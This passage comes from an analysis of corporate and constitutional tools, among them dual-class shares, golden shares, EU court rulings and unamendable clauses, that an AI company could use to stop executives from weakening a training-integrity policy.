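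These studies do not prove that extra votes caused the changes in value. Companies choose their share structure, and investors may accept founder control most readily at companies that already look promising. The effect of the shares is also hard to separate from the effect of the people who hold them. Anderson and colleagues found that founding families held the high-vote class at 89% of the dual-class companies they studied. Adams and Ferreira conclude that the evidence on value is inconclusive. The two studies of ageing companies make a reasonable case for reviewing the structure after several years, but they can't establish that seven years is the right interval.

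A safety policy that depends on a founder's votes may become less secure over time. If investors come to value founder control less after several years, they will press harder for a single class of shares when the founder is also more likely to be selling shares or preparing to leave.

### Keeping control with a smaller stake

Founders lose voting power when they sell high-vote shares and when the company issues new voting shares to pay employees or buy other businesses. Non-voting shares let them avoid both losses. Between 2012 and 2014, Google created a non-voting Class C and distributed one such share for every existing share.

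Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 100 that carry ten votes each, and the other 900 carry one vote each, so the founder has 52.6% of the votes. If shares drop to one vote when the founder sells them, selling 20 would reduce the founder's voting power to 46.5%. But if the company first gives every stockholder one non-voting share for each share they own, the founder can sell all 100 of the new shares and still have 52.6% of the votes, even though the founder's ownership falls from 10% to 5%.

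Since 1994 American stock exchanges have barred listed companies from reducing existing stockholders' voting rights. Distributing non-voting shares doesn't take a vote away from anyone, but it lets founders sell shares without losing their voting majority.

Facebook proposed a similar reclassification in 2016, which would have let Zuckerberg give away most of his shares while keeping control. His own votes were enough to pass it, so outside stockholders could not vote it down. Some of them sued, and Facebook abandoned the plan in 2017 before trial.

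### SpaceX's 2026 listing

SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, so SpaceX's share structure now determines who controls an AI company. SpaceX listed its shares in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, in what Adams and Ferreira call the largest initial public offering on record.

According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each Class B share carries ten votes and each Class A share carries one. The filing projected that Elon Musk would hold about 82.3% of the voting power after the offering if the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them, which they did. Adams and Ferreira estimate that he has about 42% of the economic interest.

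Some of Musk's votes come from shares he has not yet earned. SpaceX's board granted him 1 billion restricted Class B shares that vest only if the company reaches certain market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. The vesting of another 302 million depends on market values and on data centres beyond Earth. Musk can already vote all of these shares, which together carry about 13 billion votes, compared with about 7.4 billion for all the Class A shares.

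The Class B holders also elect a majority of the board in a separate vote. The Council of Institutional Investors notes that they keep this right, and the power to remove those directors, as long as one Class B share remains outstanding. Controlling the board therefore doesn't require the usual minimum of 9.1% of the shares. The filing's figures imply that Musk owns roughly 5.2 billion of the 5.7 billion Class B shares. He could still elect most of the directors with less than 4% of all the company's shares if the other Class B holders kept theirs, and with even fewer if they sold, because their shares would convert out of Class B.

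*Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026) quotes a clause under which Musk can be removed from the board, or as chairman or chief executive, only with the approval of a majority of the Class B voting power. He holds about nine tenths of that power. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* points out that boards at other dual-class companies typically keep formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, even if a controlling founder could then replace the board.

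SpaceX's dual-class structure does not expire on a set date. Outside investors also have limited recourse to the courts, because the company's bylaws require stockholders to hold 3% of the outstanding shares before they can sue directors on its behalf. At the offering price, that stake cost about $53 billion.

### What extra votes protect

Dual-class stock entrenches people. It protects a rule only while the people who hold the votes support that rule.

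If a company with SpaceX's voting structure put the sample training-integrity policy in its charter, the founder could block any attempt to remove the policy's two approvals, whether by investors who thought the approvals slowed development or by a hostile bidder.

The founder, however, elects a majority of the board and could have the policy removed with the board's agreement. The founder could also break the policy without changing it. Under clause 3 the outside auditor would report the breach to the board, but the directors could not dismiss the founder as chief executive, and the founder could replace most of them. A board might try to dilute its controller's votes, as CBS's board did, but directors who depend on the controller for their seats have little reason to try.

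The policy's protection could also change suddenly when the founder dies or sells their shares. If the high-vote shares convert, investors may gain the power to repeal the policy. If the charter lets the shares pass to heirs or family trusts with their extra votes, the policy depends on people who may never have supported it. An assessor should therefore ask who would hold the votes after each possible departure. This applies to Anthropic too, whose co-founders hold special voting shares.

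### Contractual limits on a controller

A charter can give founders extra votes and still limit how they use them. Petrucci examined 325 charters of companies with several share classes and sorted these limits into three groups: limits on how decisions are made, such as a separate vote by holders of low-vote shares; limits on structure, such as sunset clauses; and limits on outcomes, such as a requirement to treat all classes equally. Petrucci argues that critics tend to study these limits one at a time, so they may miss the combined effect and overstate the dangers of founder control.

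For the sample policy, whether any limit covers changes to training rules matters more than how many limits there are. An equal-treatment clause might guarantee Class A holders the same price as the founder in a merger, but it would not stop the founder from deleting the approval requirement. Requiring a separate Class A vote on changes to the policy would stop this, and the vote should exclude any Class A shares that insiders own.

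Delaware law may also allow a more direct limit. Crowe's *Misalignment Under the Radar* describes *Colon v. Bumble*, in which the Court of Chancery upheld a charter that gave each share ten votes if a "principal stockholder" owned it and one vote otherwise. The same reasoning could support a charter that gave shares their usual votes on most matters but no votes on changes to the training-integrity policy while an executive or founder owned them. The court did not rule on this reverse use, and the clause would have to deal with any class votes that the statute requires.

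Contracts outside the charter can extend a founder's control as well as limit it. Crowe cites a study of 2,100 companies that went public between 2000 and 2020, in which 24% had agreements giving particular stockholders the right to appoint directors or veto certain decisions. The investment bank Moelis & Co. signed such an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, the day before its shares began trading. It required his written consent for 18 categories of board action, which the Court of Chancery said covered "virtually everything the Board can do". After the court's decision, Delaware's legislature amended the law in 2024 to expressly allow such agreements.

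An AI company could use the same kind of agreement to restrain its founder. It would promise an outside stockholder not to change the sample policy without that stockholder's written consent, and the stockholder could sue if the company broke the promise. But the parties to a contract can normally agree to amend it, so the protection would be weak if the stockholder were an investor who wanted to keep the founder's goodwill. The agreement should therefore require the company to publish any amendment or waiver before it takes effect, and specify who would hold the consent right if the stockholder sold its shares.

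## Giving an outsider a veto: state golden shares and the EU court

A company can give an outsider a veto through a golden share instead of a contract. Private companies have issued such shares, as the news agency Reuters did with its Founders Share, but much of the case law concerns governments that sold a company and kept a veto over it.

### What governments could refuse

Governments used golden shares to decide who could control a privatised company and to ward off foreign takeovers, according to European Sources Online's *European Court of Justice rules on ‘golden shares’* (2002). Britain kept vetoes over changes of control at the defence manufacturer BAE Systems, the power generator British Energy and the network operator National Grid. According to The Independent's *BAA under threat if court rules against golden share*, the government considered all three strategically important but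 had voluntarily given up its golden shares in some other companies.

Other schemes covered sales of important assets, mergers and changes to a company's own rules. Several reached the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

| Companies | What the government could refuse or limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Privatised Portuguese banks, insurers, energy and transport companies | Holdings above 10%; foreign holdings above a set limit | Portugal lost, 2002 |
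| Elf-Aquitaine, a French oil company | Holdings above a tenth, a fifth or a third; sale or pledging of four subsidiaries | France lost, 2002 |
| SNTC and Distrigaz, Belgian pipeline and gas companies | Sale, pledging or change of use of strategic assets; board decisions contrary to energy policy | Belgium won, 2002 |
| Repsol, Telefónica, Endesa and other Spanish companies | Winding-up, merger, demerger, change of purpose, some sales of assets | Spain lost, 2003 |
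| BAA, a British airport operator | Winding-up, sale of an airport; any holding above 15% of the voting shares | Britain lost, 2003 |
| Portugal Telecom | Changes to the articles of association and other important decisions | Portugal lost, 2010 |

### How the Court reasoned

The EU treaty prohibits restrictions on the movement of capital between member states. In 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its view of when special rights in privatised companies breached that prohibition. It then sued several governments that kept such rights.

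The European Court of Justice held in *Commission v France* (2002) that a rule can restrict the movement of capital even if it treats domestic and foreign investors alike, as France argued its rules did. A rule is a restriction if it is liable to impede the purchase of shares or to dissuade investors in other member states from buying them. A minister's veto can have this effect because an investor who buys a large stake normally expects some influence over the company. If the minister can override that influence, the stake is worth less from the day of purchase, even if the minister never acts.

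A government therefore gained little by pointing out that it had not used its veto. Belgium told the Commission that it had never exercised its special rights, but it still had to justify them. Portugal promised not to use its power to limit holdings by investors from other member states. The European Court of Justice rejected that defence in *Commission of the European Communities v Portuguese Republic* (2002). Authorities can change an administrative practice at will, so investors remain uncertain of their rights until the power is removed by a binding provision with the same legal force as the one that granted it. Executives who promise not to rewrite a training-integrity policy but keep the power to do so create the same uncertainty.

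A restriction can still be lawful if it serves an acceptable purpose. The Court accepted that a state may want some influence over privatised companies that provide public or strategic services. It accepted public security as a reason, including maintaining oil and gas supplies in a crisis, but only when the danger is real and grave enough to put one of society's basic interests at risk. A government cannot decide the scope of that exception by itself, or avoid the test by citing its right to organise property ownership as it chooses.

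The European Court of Justice does not accept economic aims as a justification for golden shares. Portugal said it wanted to choose strategic partners for its companies, strengthen competition and modernise production, but the Court held that neither these aims nor the state's general financial interests could justify the restriction. *The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules* (2003), a press release from the Court, reports that it also refused to treat a tobacco company and a commercial banking group as providers of public services.

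The last part of the test is proportionality, which means that a veto must be suitable for achieving its purpose and go no further than necessary. A government may require approval before a transaction only if a less restrictive measure, such as a duty to report the transaction afterwards, would be inadequate. The criteria for approval must be objective and non-discriminatory, companies must know them in advance, and anyone affected must have a legal remedy.

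### Why France lost and Belgium won

The Court decided the French and Belgian cases on 4 June 2002. Both governments wanted to protect energy supplies, had golden shares that covered particular assets, and could send two non-voting representatives to board meetings.

A French decree required ministerial approval whenever an investor's holding in Elf-Aquitaine passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of its capital or votes. The only ground it gave for refusal was a general reference to protecting the national interest. Investors therefore could not know when the minister would refuse, and the European Court of Justice held that this breached the principle of legal certainty.

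France's second power looked more modest. The minister could oppose the sale or pledging of majority stakes in four named subsidiaries, but the company did not need approval in advance. This power failed for the same reason as the first, which was that nothing limited the minister's discretion. Limiting the power to a short list of assets and to objections made afterwards was not enough on its own to make it lawful.

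France had offered to require approval only when a purchase of shares "might threaten to disrupt" petroleum supplies. The Commission thought the change inadequate. In a note to the Commission, the French authorities had also stressed that they wanted to keep Elf's decision-making centre in France and that they feared a takeover by a company from outside the EU. They connected these aims to oil supplies by arguing that France could requisition Elf's foreign reserves only if its headquarters stayed in the country. A power to protect the "national interest" would have let a minister pursue any of these aims without saying which.

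The Belgian scheme worked differently, as the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002) sets out:

- SNTC had to notify the energy minister before selling, pledging or changing the use of its major pipelines. The minister then had 21 days to object.
- Government representatives on the board had four working days to challenge a decision that they thought contrary to energy policy. Their challenge suspended the decision.
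- The minister then had eight working days to annul it. If the minister did nothing, the decision became final.

Essentially the same rules applied to Distrigaz and its strategic assets. The Court emphasised that Belgium respected the companies' freedom to make decisions. They did not need approval, and the government had to take the initiative and meet strict deadlines to intervene. It could intervene only over strategic assets and related management decisions, and only in response to a threat to energy policy. The minister had to give formal reasons, which a court could review.

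The Commission argued that Belgium could have used long-term supply planning or detailed technical standards instead. The Court doubted that planning would allow a fast enough response in a crisis and thought detailed standards might restrict companies more than an occasional objection would.

The criteria in the Belgian decrees were loose enough to leave a good deal to the minister's judgment, since they let the minister object "if the Minister considers" that a transaction harms the national interest in the energy sector. The Court accepted that the minister had to give reasons and that courts could effectively review the decision because Belgium said so in its written pleadings and at the hearing, and the Commission did not contradict it. A company should write these safeguards into the terms of the veto rather than depend on a court to find them.

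The Spanish case shows that a right to challenge the state's decisions in court is not enough if the law gives judges no precise criteria for reviewing them. Spain pointed out that its scheme would last only ten years, but the European Court of Justice held that a time limit did not cure the breach caused by excessive discretion.

Britain argued that its golden share in BAA was a matter of private company law, because the company's articles of association created it. Britain chose not to argue that the public interest justified the share, and it lost. As *Vrij verkeer van kapitaal* explains, the Court held that the restrictions did not arise from the normal operation of company law and that the state had acted as a public authority. In September 2003 the government announced that it would redeem the share.

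### Volkswagen's 80% rule

Volkswagen had no golden share. A German law of 1960 instead combined several protections, one of which survived a judgment against the others. Hamilton (2013), in *European Court of Justice Rejects European Commission Action against Germany*, traces the law to a bargain with workers and trade unions. They gave up a claim to own the company in return for protection against any large shareholder taking control. The federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each held 20% of the shares, and the law gave them three advantages:

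- Each could appoint two members of the supervisory board as long as it held any shares.
- No shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes, however many shares it owned.
- Certain decisions needed 80% of the shares represented at a meeting, instead of the 75% that general German company law required.

The 80% rule lowered the blocking stake from 25% to 20%, the size of each government's holding. The law counted only shares represented at the meeting, so at 90% attendance, 18% of all shares was enough to block a decision. The voting cap also protected the governments, since an investor who owned 60% of Volkswagen could cast no more votes than Lower Saxony. According to Just Auto, the law hindered the carmaker Porsche when it tried to take over Volkswagen in 2008. The bid failed, and Volkswagen later bought Porsche.

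In 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled against Germany. According to its press release, *The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital* (2007), the Court accepted that the cap and the 80% rule might each help or harm any shareholder. Together, however, they gave the public shareholders more influence than an investment of that size would normally bring, which could deter investors from other countries. The right to appoint board members had the same effect. Germany said the law protected workers, jobs and minority shareholders, but did not explain why these aims required such a strong position for the state.

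Germany then repealed the board seats and the voting cap but kept the 80% rule. The Commission returned to court and, according to Agence Europe's *moves to reject commissions action on vw law*, proposed a penalty of €282,275.20 a day. The Court dismissed the case in October 2013. It had condemned the 80% rule in 2007 only in combination with the cap, so repealing the cap was enough to comply. Volkswagen's articles of association contained a similar 80% rule, but the Court refused to consider it because the 2007 judgment had concerned only the Volkswagen law.

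The Court decided only whether Germany had carried out the earlier judgment, although DW's *Court backs special law* (2013) reported that the Court saw no breach of EU rules. The Advocate General, who gives the Court an independent opinion before it rules, had said that the case would not settle whether a 20% blocking minority was lawful by itself.

With the cap gone, an investor who owned 79% of Volkswagen could win ordinary votes but could not pass a decision that needed 80% if Lower Saxony opposed it. To keep its veto, Lower Saxony must hold a large and expensive stake, whereas the holder of a golden share needs only one share.

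As the case shows, each protection in a package should work on its own, because a court or a later board may remove the others. It also helps to put the same requirement in two documents that different people control. If Germany had repealed the 80% rule in the statute, the same rule would have stayed in Volkswagen's articles until the shareholders changed it.

### Portugal Telecom and the sale of Vivo

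Portugal set up Portugal Telecom in 1994 and privatised it in five stages from 1995, according to the European Court of Justice's German-language press release *Das Halten von „golden shares“ an Portugal Telecom durch den portugiesischen Staat* (2010). The state kept 500 golden shares, which let it veto changes to the articles of association and other important decisions.

The Commission had already challenged these rights when the Spanish company Telefónica offered €7.15 billion for Portugal Telecom's stake in Vivo, then Brazil's largest mobile phone company. The two companies owned Vivo jointly. Portugal Telecom's shareholders voted overwhelmingly to sell, but the state used its golden shares to block the sale. City A.M.'s *PT's golden shares ruled illegal by EU* reports that this stunned investors.

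The Court ruled against Portugal the following week, on 8 July 2010. According to Telecompaper's *EU court rules govt's golden shares in PT illegal*, the Court found that the shares gave the state disproportionate influence over the company, were liable to discourage investors from other member states, and lacked adequate justification.

The ruling didn't immediately end the government's influence. The government said it respected the decision but would look for ways to comply that also protected national interests. City A.M. reports that some analysts took this to mean it would seek concessions from Telefónica. Later that month Portugal Telecom agreed to sell its stake for €7.5 billion, €350 million more than the offer the state had blocked. The veto may have helped raise the price, although Telefónica had already improved earlier bids, which showed it was willing to pay more.

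A broad veto therefore lets its holder block a decision it doesn't much mind in order to win something else it wants. At an AI company, a guardian with a veto over every major decision could refuse a financing round until the company agreed to an unrelated demand. If the veto covered only changes to the training-integrity policy, the guardian would have less to bargain with, and outsiders could more easily see when it was misusing the veto.

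### From shares to statutes, and back

European governments have increasingly replaced golden shares with powers set out in legislation. Italy's 2012 "golden power" statute lets the government veto or impose conditions on certain transactions and company resolutions in defence, national security and strategic sectors such as energy, transport and communications. The government doesn't need to own a share to use this power, and because the power comes from statute, shareholders cannot remove it by amending the company's articles.

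Many countries also screen foreign investment. A buyer must notify the government before acquiring a sensitive company, and the government may approve the purchase, attach conditions or refuse it. An EU regulation adopted in 2019 set common rules and a system for sharing information, but left the decision to each member state. Screening would do little to protect a training-integrity policy, because executives can rewrite the policy without anyone buying the company. Italy's power to veto company resolutions is a closer precedent, but it would not cover a change that management could make without a resolution.

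The golden share itself returned in the United States in 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. As part of an agreement that let the purchase proceed, the American government received a golden share in U.S. Steel. The company needs the government's consent to take steps such as:

- moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or changing its name
- reincorporating outside the United States
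- reducing the investments that Nippon Steel had promised
- moving production or jobs out of the country
- closing certain plants before agreed dates

These items are much more specific than the French "national interest". But a list can make clear which decisions need the government's consent without setting out when the government should give it.

In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. News reports said the Commerce Secretary warned the company that the government would use its golden share to prevent this, and U.S. Steel reversed its plan. Because the company gave way to the warning, the government never issued a formal refusal with reasons that a court could review. This fits the European Court's view that a veto can influence a company without anyone using it.

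That influence could be useful for a safety rule, because executives may drop a harmful proposal if they expect the guardian to refuse it. But it could also put pressure on the company that outsiders can't see. A charter could require the guardian and the company to record every discussion of a possible veto and give the record to the outside auditor.

### Drafting a veto for the sample policy

The European cases favour vetoes that cover a few named decisions and require the holder to act quickly, give reasons and accept review. A charter clause that applied those features to the sample training-integrity policy might read:

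> The company must give the guardian 21 days' written notice before it weakens, suspends or repeals clauses 1 to 3. The guardian may refuse the change if it would reduce the number or independence of the approvers, let anyone alter or erase the log, or limit the auditor's access. The guardian must give written reasons for refusing. No change takes effect before the 21 days have ended or while a refusal stands. The company may ask an independent arbitrator to decide whether a refusal meets these criteria.

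The charter would also have to identify the guardian and specify who chooses the arbitrator. If executives choose either, they can regain much of the control that the veto took away.

Executives might try to avoid the veto by not telling the guardian about a change. The Belgian decrees handled this well. They gave the government's representatives four days to challenge a decision, counted from the board meeting if the company had properly invited them, and otherwise from when they learned of the decision. Likewise, the 21 days in the sample clause start only when the guardian receives notice. A guardian could also send a non-voting observer to board meetings, as Belgium did, so that it wouldn't depend entirely on executives for information.

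The drafter must also decide what happens if the guardian doesn't respond. Under the Belgian rules, the company's decision stood unless there was an objection. This protects the company from a slow guardian, but it also helps executives who have chosen a passive one. The drafter could instead require the guardian's written consent before any change. The European Court was wary of prior approval because it burdens investors, but that burden may be acceptable when the clause covers only changes that weaken a safety policy.

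The case for prior consent is stronger for model training than for pipelines. A court may be able to reverse a pipeline sale that broke the rules, but once executives release copies of a model trained under weakened rules, a later refusal cannot recall them all. The sample clause therefore delays every change that weakens the rules until the notice period ends. To avoid holding up urgent repairs, the charter could let the guardian approve a change sooner, as long as it did so in writing and told the auditor.

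Finally, the charter should restrict who can hold the share. Belgium's special rights lasted only while the state owned the golden share, and the state could not transfer it without prior authority from the legislature. A private guardian needs a similar restriction. Otherwise executives or friendly investors could buy the share, or persuade the guardian to give it up. The charter could allow transfers only to a successor that meets stated tests of independence, and set out how to appoint that successor if the guardian ceases to exist.

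### What European law does not settle

EU free-movement law restrains governments, so it does not govern a veto that a private trust holds over a Delaware company. Britain could not defend its BAA share as an ordinary private arrangement because the state had created special rights for itself. A trust that receives its share from a company's founders, by contrast, would not need to show that public security justified its veto.

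A Delaware court would be more likely to ask whether the charter validly created the veto and whether its wording covered the disputed decision. A Delaware charter can require the vote of a particular series of stock, so a company could create a one-share series, give the share to a trust, and require the trust's vote for any amendment to the charter clause that contains the policy. U.S. Steel is a Delaware corporation, which suggests that the form is workable there, but the government's role in that agreement makes it an imperfect precedent for a private trust.

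Where the EU treaty does not apply, a company could give its guardian broader discretion than France had. One argument for this is that drafters in 2026 cannot foresee every way to weaken a training rule, and executives could look for changes that fall just outside the listed criteria. A guardian that could refuse any harmful change would be harder to evade. But a vague power would make investors more cautious and give the guardian more to bargain with. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the list of decisions short and add one broader ground for refusal, such as a finding that a change "makes secret alteration of a model's goals materially easier". The guardian would still have to explain that finding, and an arbitrator could review it.

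The judgments also offer little evidence on whether these vetoes achieve their purpose. The Court asked whether a veto restricted investors too much, and had no reason to ask whether the minister would use it when necessary. Belgium successfully defended special rights that, by its own account in 1998, it had never used. Its victory is good evidence that a limited veto can survive a legal challenge, but little evidence of how well the veto would have protected Belgium's gas supply in a crisis. A company choosing a guardian has to look for other evidence, such as whether the candidate has refused powerful people before and has the staff and money to do it again.

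## Forbidding change altogether: unamendable clauses

A guardian with a veto can still agree to a change, so executives who want the change can keep pressing for it. Under an unamendable clause, nobody has the power to agree. Most experience with such clauses comes from national constitutions, and the best-known example is in Germany's Basic Law of 1949.

### Germany's eternity clause

The German parliament can change most of the Basic Law if two thirds of the Bundestag and two thirds of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, agree. Article 79(3) puts four matters beyond the reach of any majority:

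- the division of the country into states
- the states' participation, in principle, in federal lawmaking
- the principles in Article 1, which protects human dignity and commits Germany to human rights
- the principles in Article 20, which include democracy, federalism and the rule of law

Because the article protects principles, parliament can still rewrite individual rights. For example, it may narrow the right to privacy at home as long as the change respects human dignity.

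In *Introduction*, an editorial on unamendable clauses in Europe, Garlicki and Roznai (2019) trace Germany's clause to the country's experience under the Weimar Constitution of 1919, which set no such limits on what a two-thirds majority could do. In March 1933, after arresting or driving out the Communist deputies, the Nazis won a two-thirds majority for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. A supermajority rule offers little protection once a faction can get the votes by intimidation.

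The Federal Constitutional Court enforces Article 79(3) and can declare an amendment void. People who think an amendment violates their basic rights can bring a complaint themselves, so enforcement doesn't depend on the government or the majority that passed the amendment.

### Clauses without an enforcer

Unamendable clauses have become much more common. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, reports how many of the constitutions enacted in each period contained one.

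| Period of enactment | Constitutions with an unamendable clause |
|---|---|
| 1789–1944 | 17% |
| 1945–1988 | 27% |
| 1989–2013 | 53% |

The figures show how popular unamendable clauses are with drafters, but not how well they work. In 1884 France barred amendments to its republican form of government, and its present constitution keeps the rule. But in 2003 the Constitutional Council held that it had no power to review constitutional amendments, so it would not stop parliament from abolishing the republic through the amendment procedure.

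Roznai thinks that even an unamendable clause no one enforces can make politicians hesitate and force a public debate before they remove it. Neither effect would restrain an executive at an AI company who changed a training rule in secret.

Rodean (2021), reviewing Roznai's book, thinks the hardest question is who can declare an amendment unconstitutional, and when or whether they should. An AI company that made its training-integrity policy unamendable would have to answer the same question. Its charter could require the company to notify an outside trust of every proposed amendment, and the trust could hold a share so that it could sue as a stockholder. But an enforcer may still fail to protect the clause. In Honduras, judges set aside an unamendable limit on presidential terms in 2015.

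### Limits that judges found in India

India's constitution has no unamendable clause, but the country's Supreme Court decided that some constitutional principles cannot be amended. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, had challenged land reform laws that affected the monastery's property, along with constitutional amendments that strengthened Parliament's position in such disputes. In April 1973 the court ruled by seven to six that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not alter its "basic structure".

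The majority reasoned that a constitution must survive any use of the power to amend it. The judges listed different features as part of the basic structure, but their lists overlapped on matters such as democracy and the separation of powers. They also struck down the part of one amendment that would have stopped courts from checking whether certain laws served their declared purposes.

Two later disputes tested the doctrine more severely. In 1975 a court voided Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to Parliament. While her appeal was pending, Parliament amended the constitution to bar courts from reviewing the prime minister's election. The Supreme Court struck down that provision, though it upheld her election on other grounds. In 1976 Parliament passed another amendment, declaring that its amending power had no limits and that no court could question an amendment. The Supreme Court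 struck that down in 1980, holding that the limits on Parliament's amending power were part of the basic structure.

The Indian cases show that a determined court can protect principles from amendment even without a written clause. A company should not count on similar protection, because Delaware courts generally interpret a charter as a contract among stockholders, which gives a judge little reason to find a training policy too fundamental to amend. The charter has to state any such limit expressly.

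### Upholding an amendment by narrowing it

Germany's constitution has a written unamendable clause, but in the two leading cases the constitutional court upheld the amendments being challenged. The first case concerned Article 10 of the Basic Law, which protects the secrecy of mail and telephone calls. In 1968 parliament amended the article so that a law could authorise surveillance without telling the person affected, and replace review by courts with review by bodies that parliament appointed.

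The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 1970 by five votes to three, according to a translation published by Taiwan's Judicial Yuan. It interpreted the amendment narrowly, as requiring the state to tell people about the surveillance once this would no longer jeopardise its purpose. The Court therefore struck down a provision of the surveillance statute that ruled out notification even then, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Klass and Others v. Germany*. The three dissenters thought the amendment plainly allowed the state to keep surveillance secret permanently. In their view, judges could not uphold it by giving it a milder meaning, and it was void under Article 79(3).

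The second case concerned listening devices in private homes. Parliament amended Article 13 in 1998 to permit them in criminal investigations, but only for particularly serious crimes listed by law, only as a last resort, and only where the suspect was presumably present. Three judges had to approve the warrant, except in urgent cases. DW's *German Eavesdropping Law Unconstitutional* (2004) reports that three politicians from the liberal FDP challenged the law, even though their party had belonged to the government that passed it.

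The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004) upheld this amendment too, but found that human dignity protects a core of private life that the state may never enter, however serious the crime. Conversations with close family generally fall within that core unless they directly concern a crime. The amendment did not include this limit, but the Court reasoned that parliament did not have to repeat every other constitutional rule when it amended one article, so it read the amendment together with the guarantee of dignity. Investigators must therefore stop listening if they enter the protected core, and must delete any recording of it.

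The Court then found that parts of the criminal procedure code did not meet this standard and gave parliament until June 2005 to correct them. Two judges dissented and would have held the amendment itself void. The German weekly Jungle World names them as Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt.

In both cases, Article 79(3) limited what the state could do under the amendments. But the broader wording stayed in the constitution, so anyone who read only the text would misjudge what it allowed. This would be more dangerous in an AI company. Suppose executives amended the sample policy so that one person could approve changes to training data "in urgent cases". A guardian could let the amendment stand by interpreting "urgent cases" to mean active security breaches, but engineers would still see only the original words. The guardian should instead refuse the amendment until the company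 writes the narrower meaning into it.

### Whether judges should have the last word

When a court strikes down a law, a legislature that disagrees can often respond by amending the constitution. If the court can also strike down the amendment, the legislature has no ordinary way to respond. Critics call this undemocratic, particularly in India, where judges established this power in 1973 by a single vote and with no express clause to apply.

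Roznai defends unamendable clauses with a theory of delegation. The people who make a constitution hold what he calls the primary constituent power. They give the amending body a secondary power, which it holds in trust. That body must obey the limits in the constitution and may not use its power to destroy the constitution itself. On this view, a court that strikes down an amendment for breaking those limits is enforcing the people's instructions. The people can still replace the whole constitution, because an unamendable clause binds only the secondary power.

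*Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment* (Sijoria, 2018) defends the courts of India, Colombia and Benin on similar grounds, arguing that the doctrine has a basis in their constitutions and reflects the true nature of democracy.

The delegation theory gives a reason for limiting the power to amend, but it doesn't show that judges should decide what the limits are. It also depends on the original constitution having come from the people, but Roznai himself notes that foreign powers imposed some constitutions, such as those of Germany and Japan after 1945.

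Indira Gandhi's case offers a more practical defence. If no court could have reviewed the amendment, her parliamentary majority would have decided whether she was above the law. Somebody has to decide the limits of a power, and the people who hold it are a poor choice. The same argument applies to executives who propose changing the rules that restrain them. It justifies an outside decision-maker, but not one with unlimited discretion, and it is stronger when the limits are written down, as they are in Germany.

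### Two-step amendment

Even a clear clause with a willing enforcer can have a gap in its wording. Suppose that a charter contains the sample policy and two other provisions:

> A. Holders of two thirds of the votes may amend any provision of this charter, except where the charter forbids it.
> B. Nobody may amend the training-integrity policy.

Provision B protects the policy but not itself. Holders of two thirds of the votes can therefore use provision A to delete B, then use A again to amend the policy. Both steps follow the charter's wording, so B only makes them hold a second vote.

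Roznai finds that most of the world's unamendable clauses do not protect themselves from amendment, and Portugal's 1989 revision shows that politicians will use this gap. Portugal's 1976 constitution, adopted after a revolution, listed matters that no later amendment could touch, including the collective ownership of the main means of production. The 1989 revision amended the list, now in Article 288, and removed that item. This helped make it possible for Portugal to sell the nationalised banks and insurers whose share rules it later defended before the European Court of Justice.

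Nobody asked Portugal's constitutional court to review the change. Roznai quotes a Portuguese scholar, da Cunha, who thought the change undermined the constitution's force altogether. But the protected item reflected the politics of 1976, and a later generation had good reason to reconsider it. The revision shows how an unamendable clause can be defeated and why people sometimes should be able to defeat one.

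Scholars disagree about whether such a manoeuvre is lawful. Some accept it if the legislature takes the two steps in order. Others would also accept a single act that repeals both the protection and the protected rule, since the result is the same. Roznai rejects both views and thinks courts should treat every unamendable clause as if it also protected itself, because otherwise the clause would mean almost nothing. He borrows the phrase "fraud upon the constitution" to describe a legislature removing the protection in order to change the protected rule.

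Roznai's reading explains why anyone would write such a clause. It also requires a judge to add words to the clause, and a company can't be sure that a judge will. Roznai advises drafters to include the missing words in the text.

### Protecting the protective clause

Double entrenchment closes the gap by covering both the rule and the provision that protects it. In the example, provision B would become:

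> B. No amendment may remove or weaken the training-integrity policy or this provision.

Philosophers have argued over whether a rule can govern its own amendment in this way. In 1969 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross set out a puzzle that runs roughly as follows:

1. The constitution can be changed only by procedure P.
2. Using P, the legislature adopts a rule that the constitution can be changed only by procedure Q.
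3. Therefore the constitution can be changed only by procedure Q.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, which is the new rule's only source of authority. Ross thought a valid argument could not do this. He concluded that a legal system must rest on a more basic, unwritten norm that requires people to obey the authority named in the amendment rule until that authority names a successor. Q can then replace P without contradiction.

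In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), the American philosopher Peter Suber accepted the contradiction but denied that it made the change invalid. Legislatures amend their own amendment rules, and courts and citizens treat the results as law. Suber argued that this acceptance makes the new rule valid, even if it cannot be deduced from the old one.

Suber's account poses a problem for drafters, because if acceptance makes a change to the amendment rule valid, it can also make valid a change that a self-protecting clause forbids. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. According to Roznai, Kelsen thought that a norm could validly prohibit its own repeal but still lose its validity once people stopped following it.

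Double entrenchment is still worth using, because it removes the easiest argument for a change and gives the guardian a clear text to enforce. It should also cover the general amendment rule, provision A in the example. Otherwise someone could rewrite A to override B, much as El Salvador's legislature made amendments easier in 2025 by changing its amendment rule. But double entrenchment does not provide an enforcer or stop people from replacing the whole document.

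The force of an unamendable clause may also depend on when it was adopted. Roznai argues that only the makers of the original constitution can bind those who amend it. An amendment cannot make itself unamendable, in this account, because a later amendment comes from the same authority and has equal force. On this view, a later amendment could have repealed the proposed Corwin Amendment of 1861, which would have barred the United States Congress from ever abolishing slavery.

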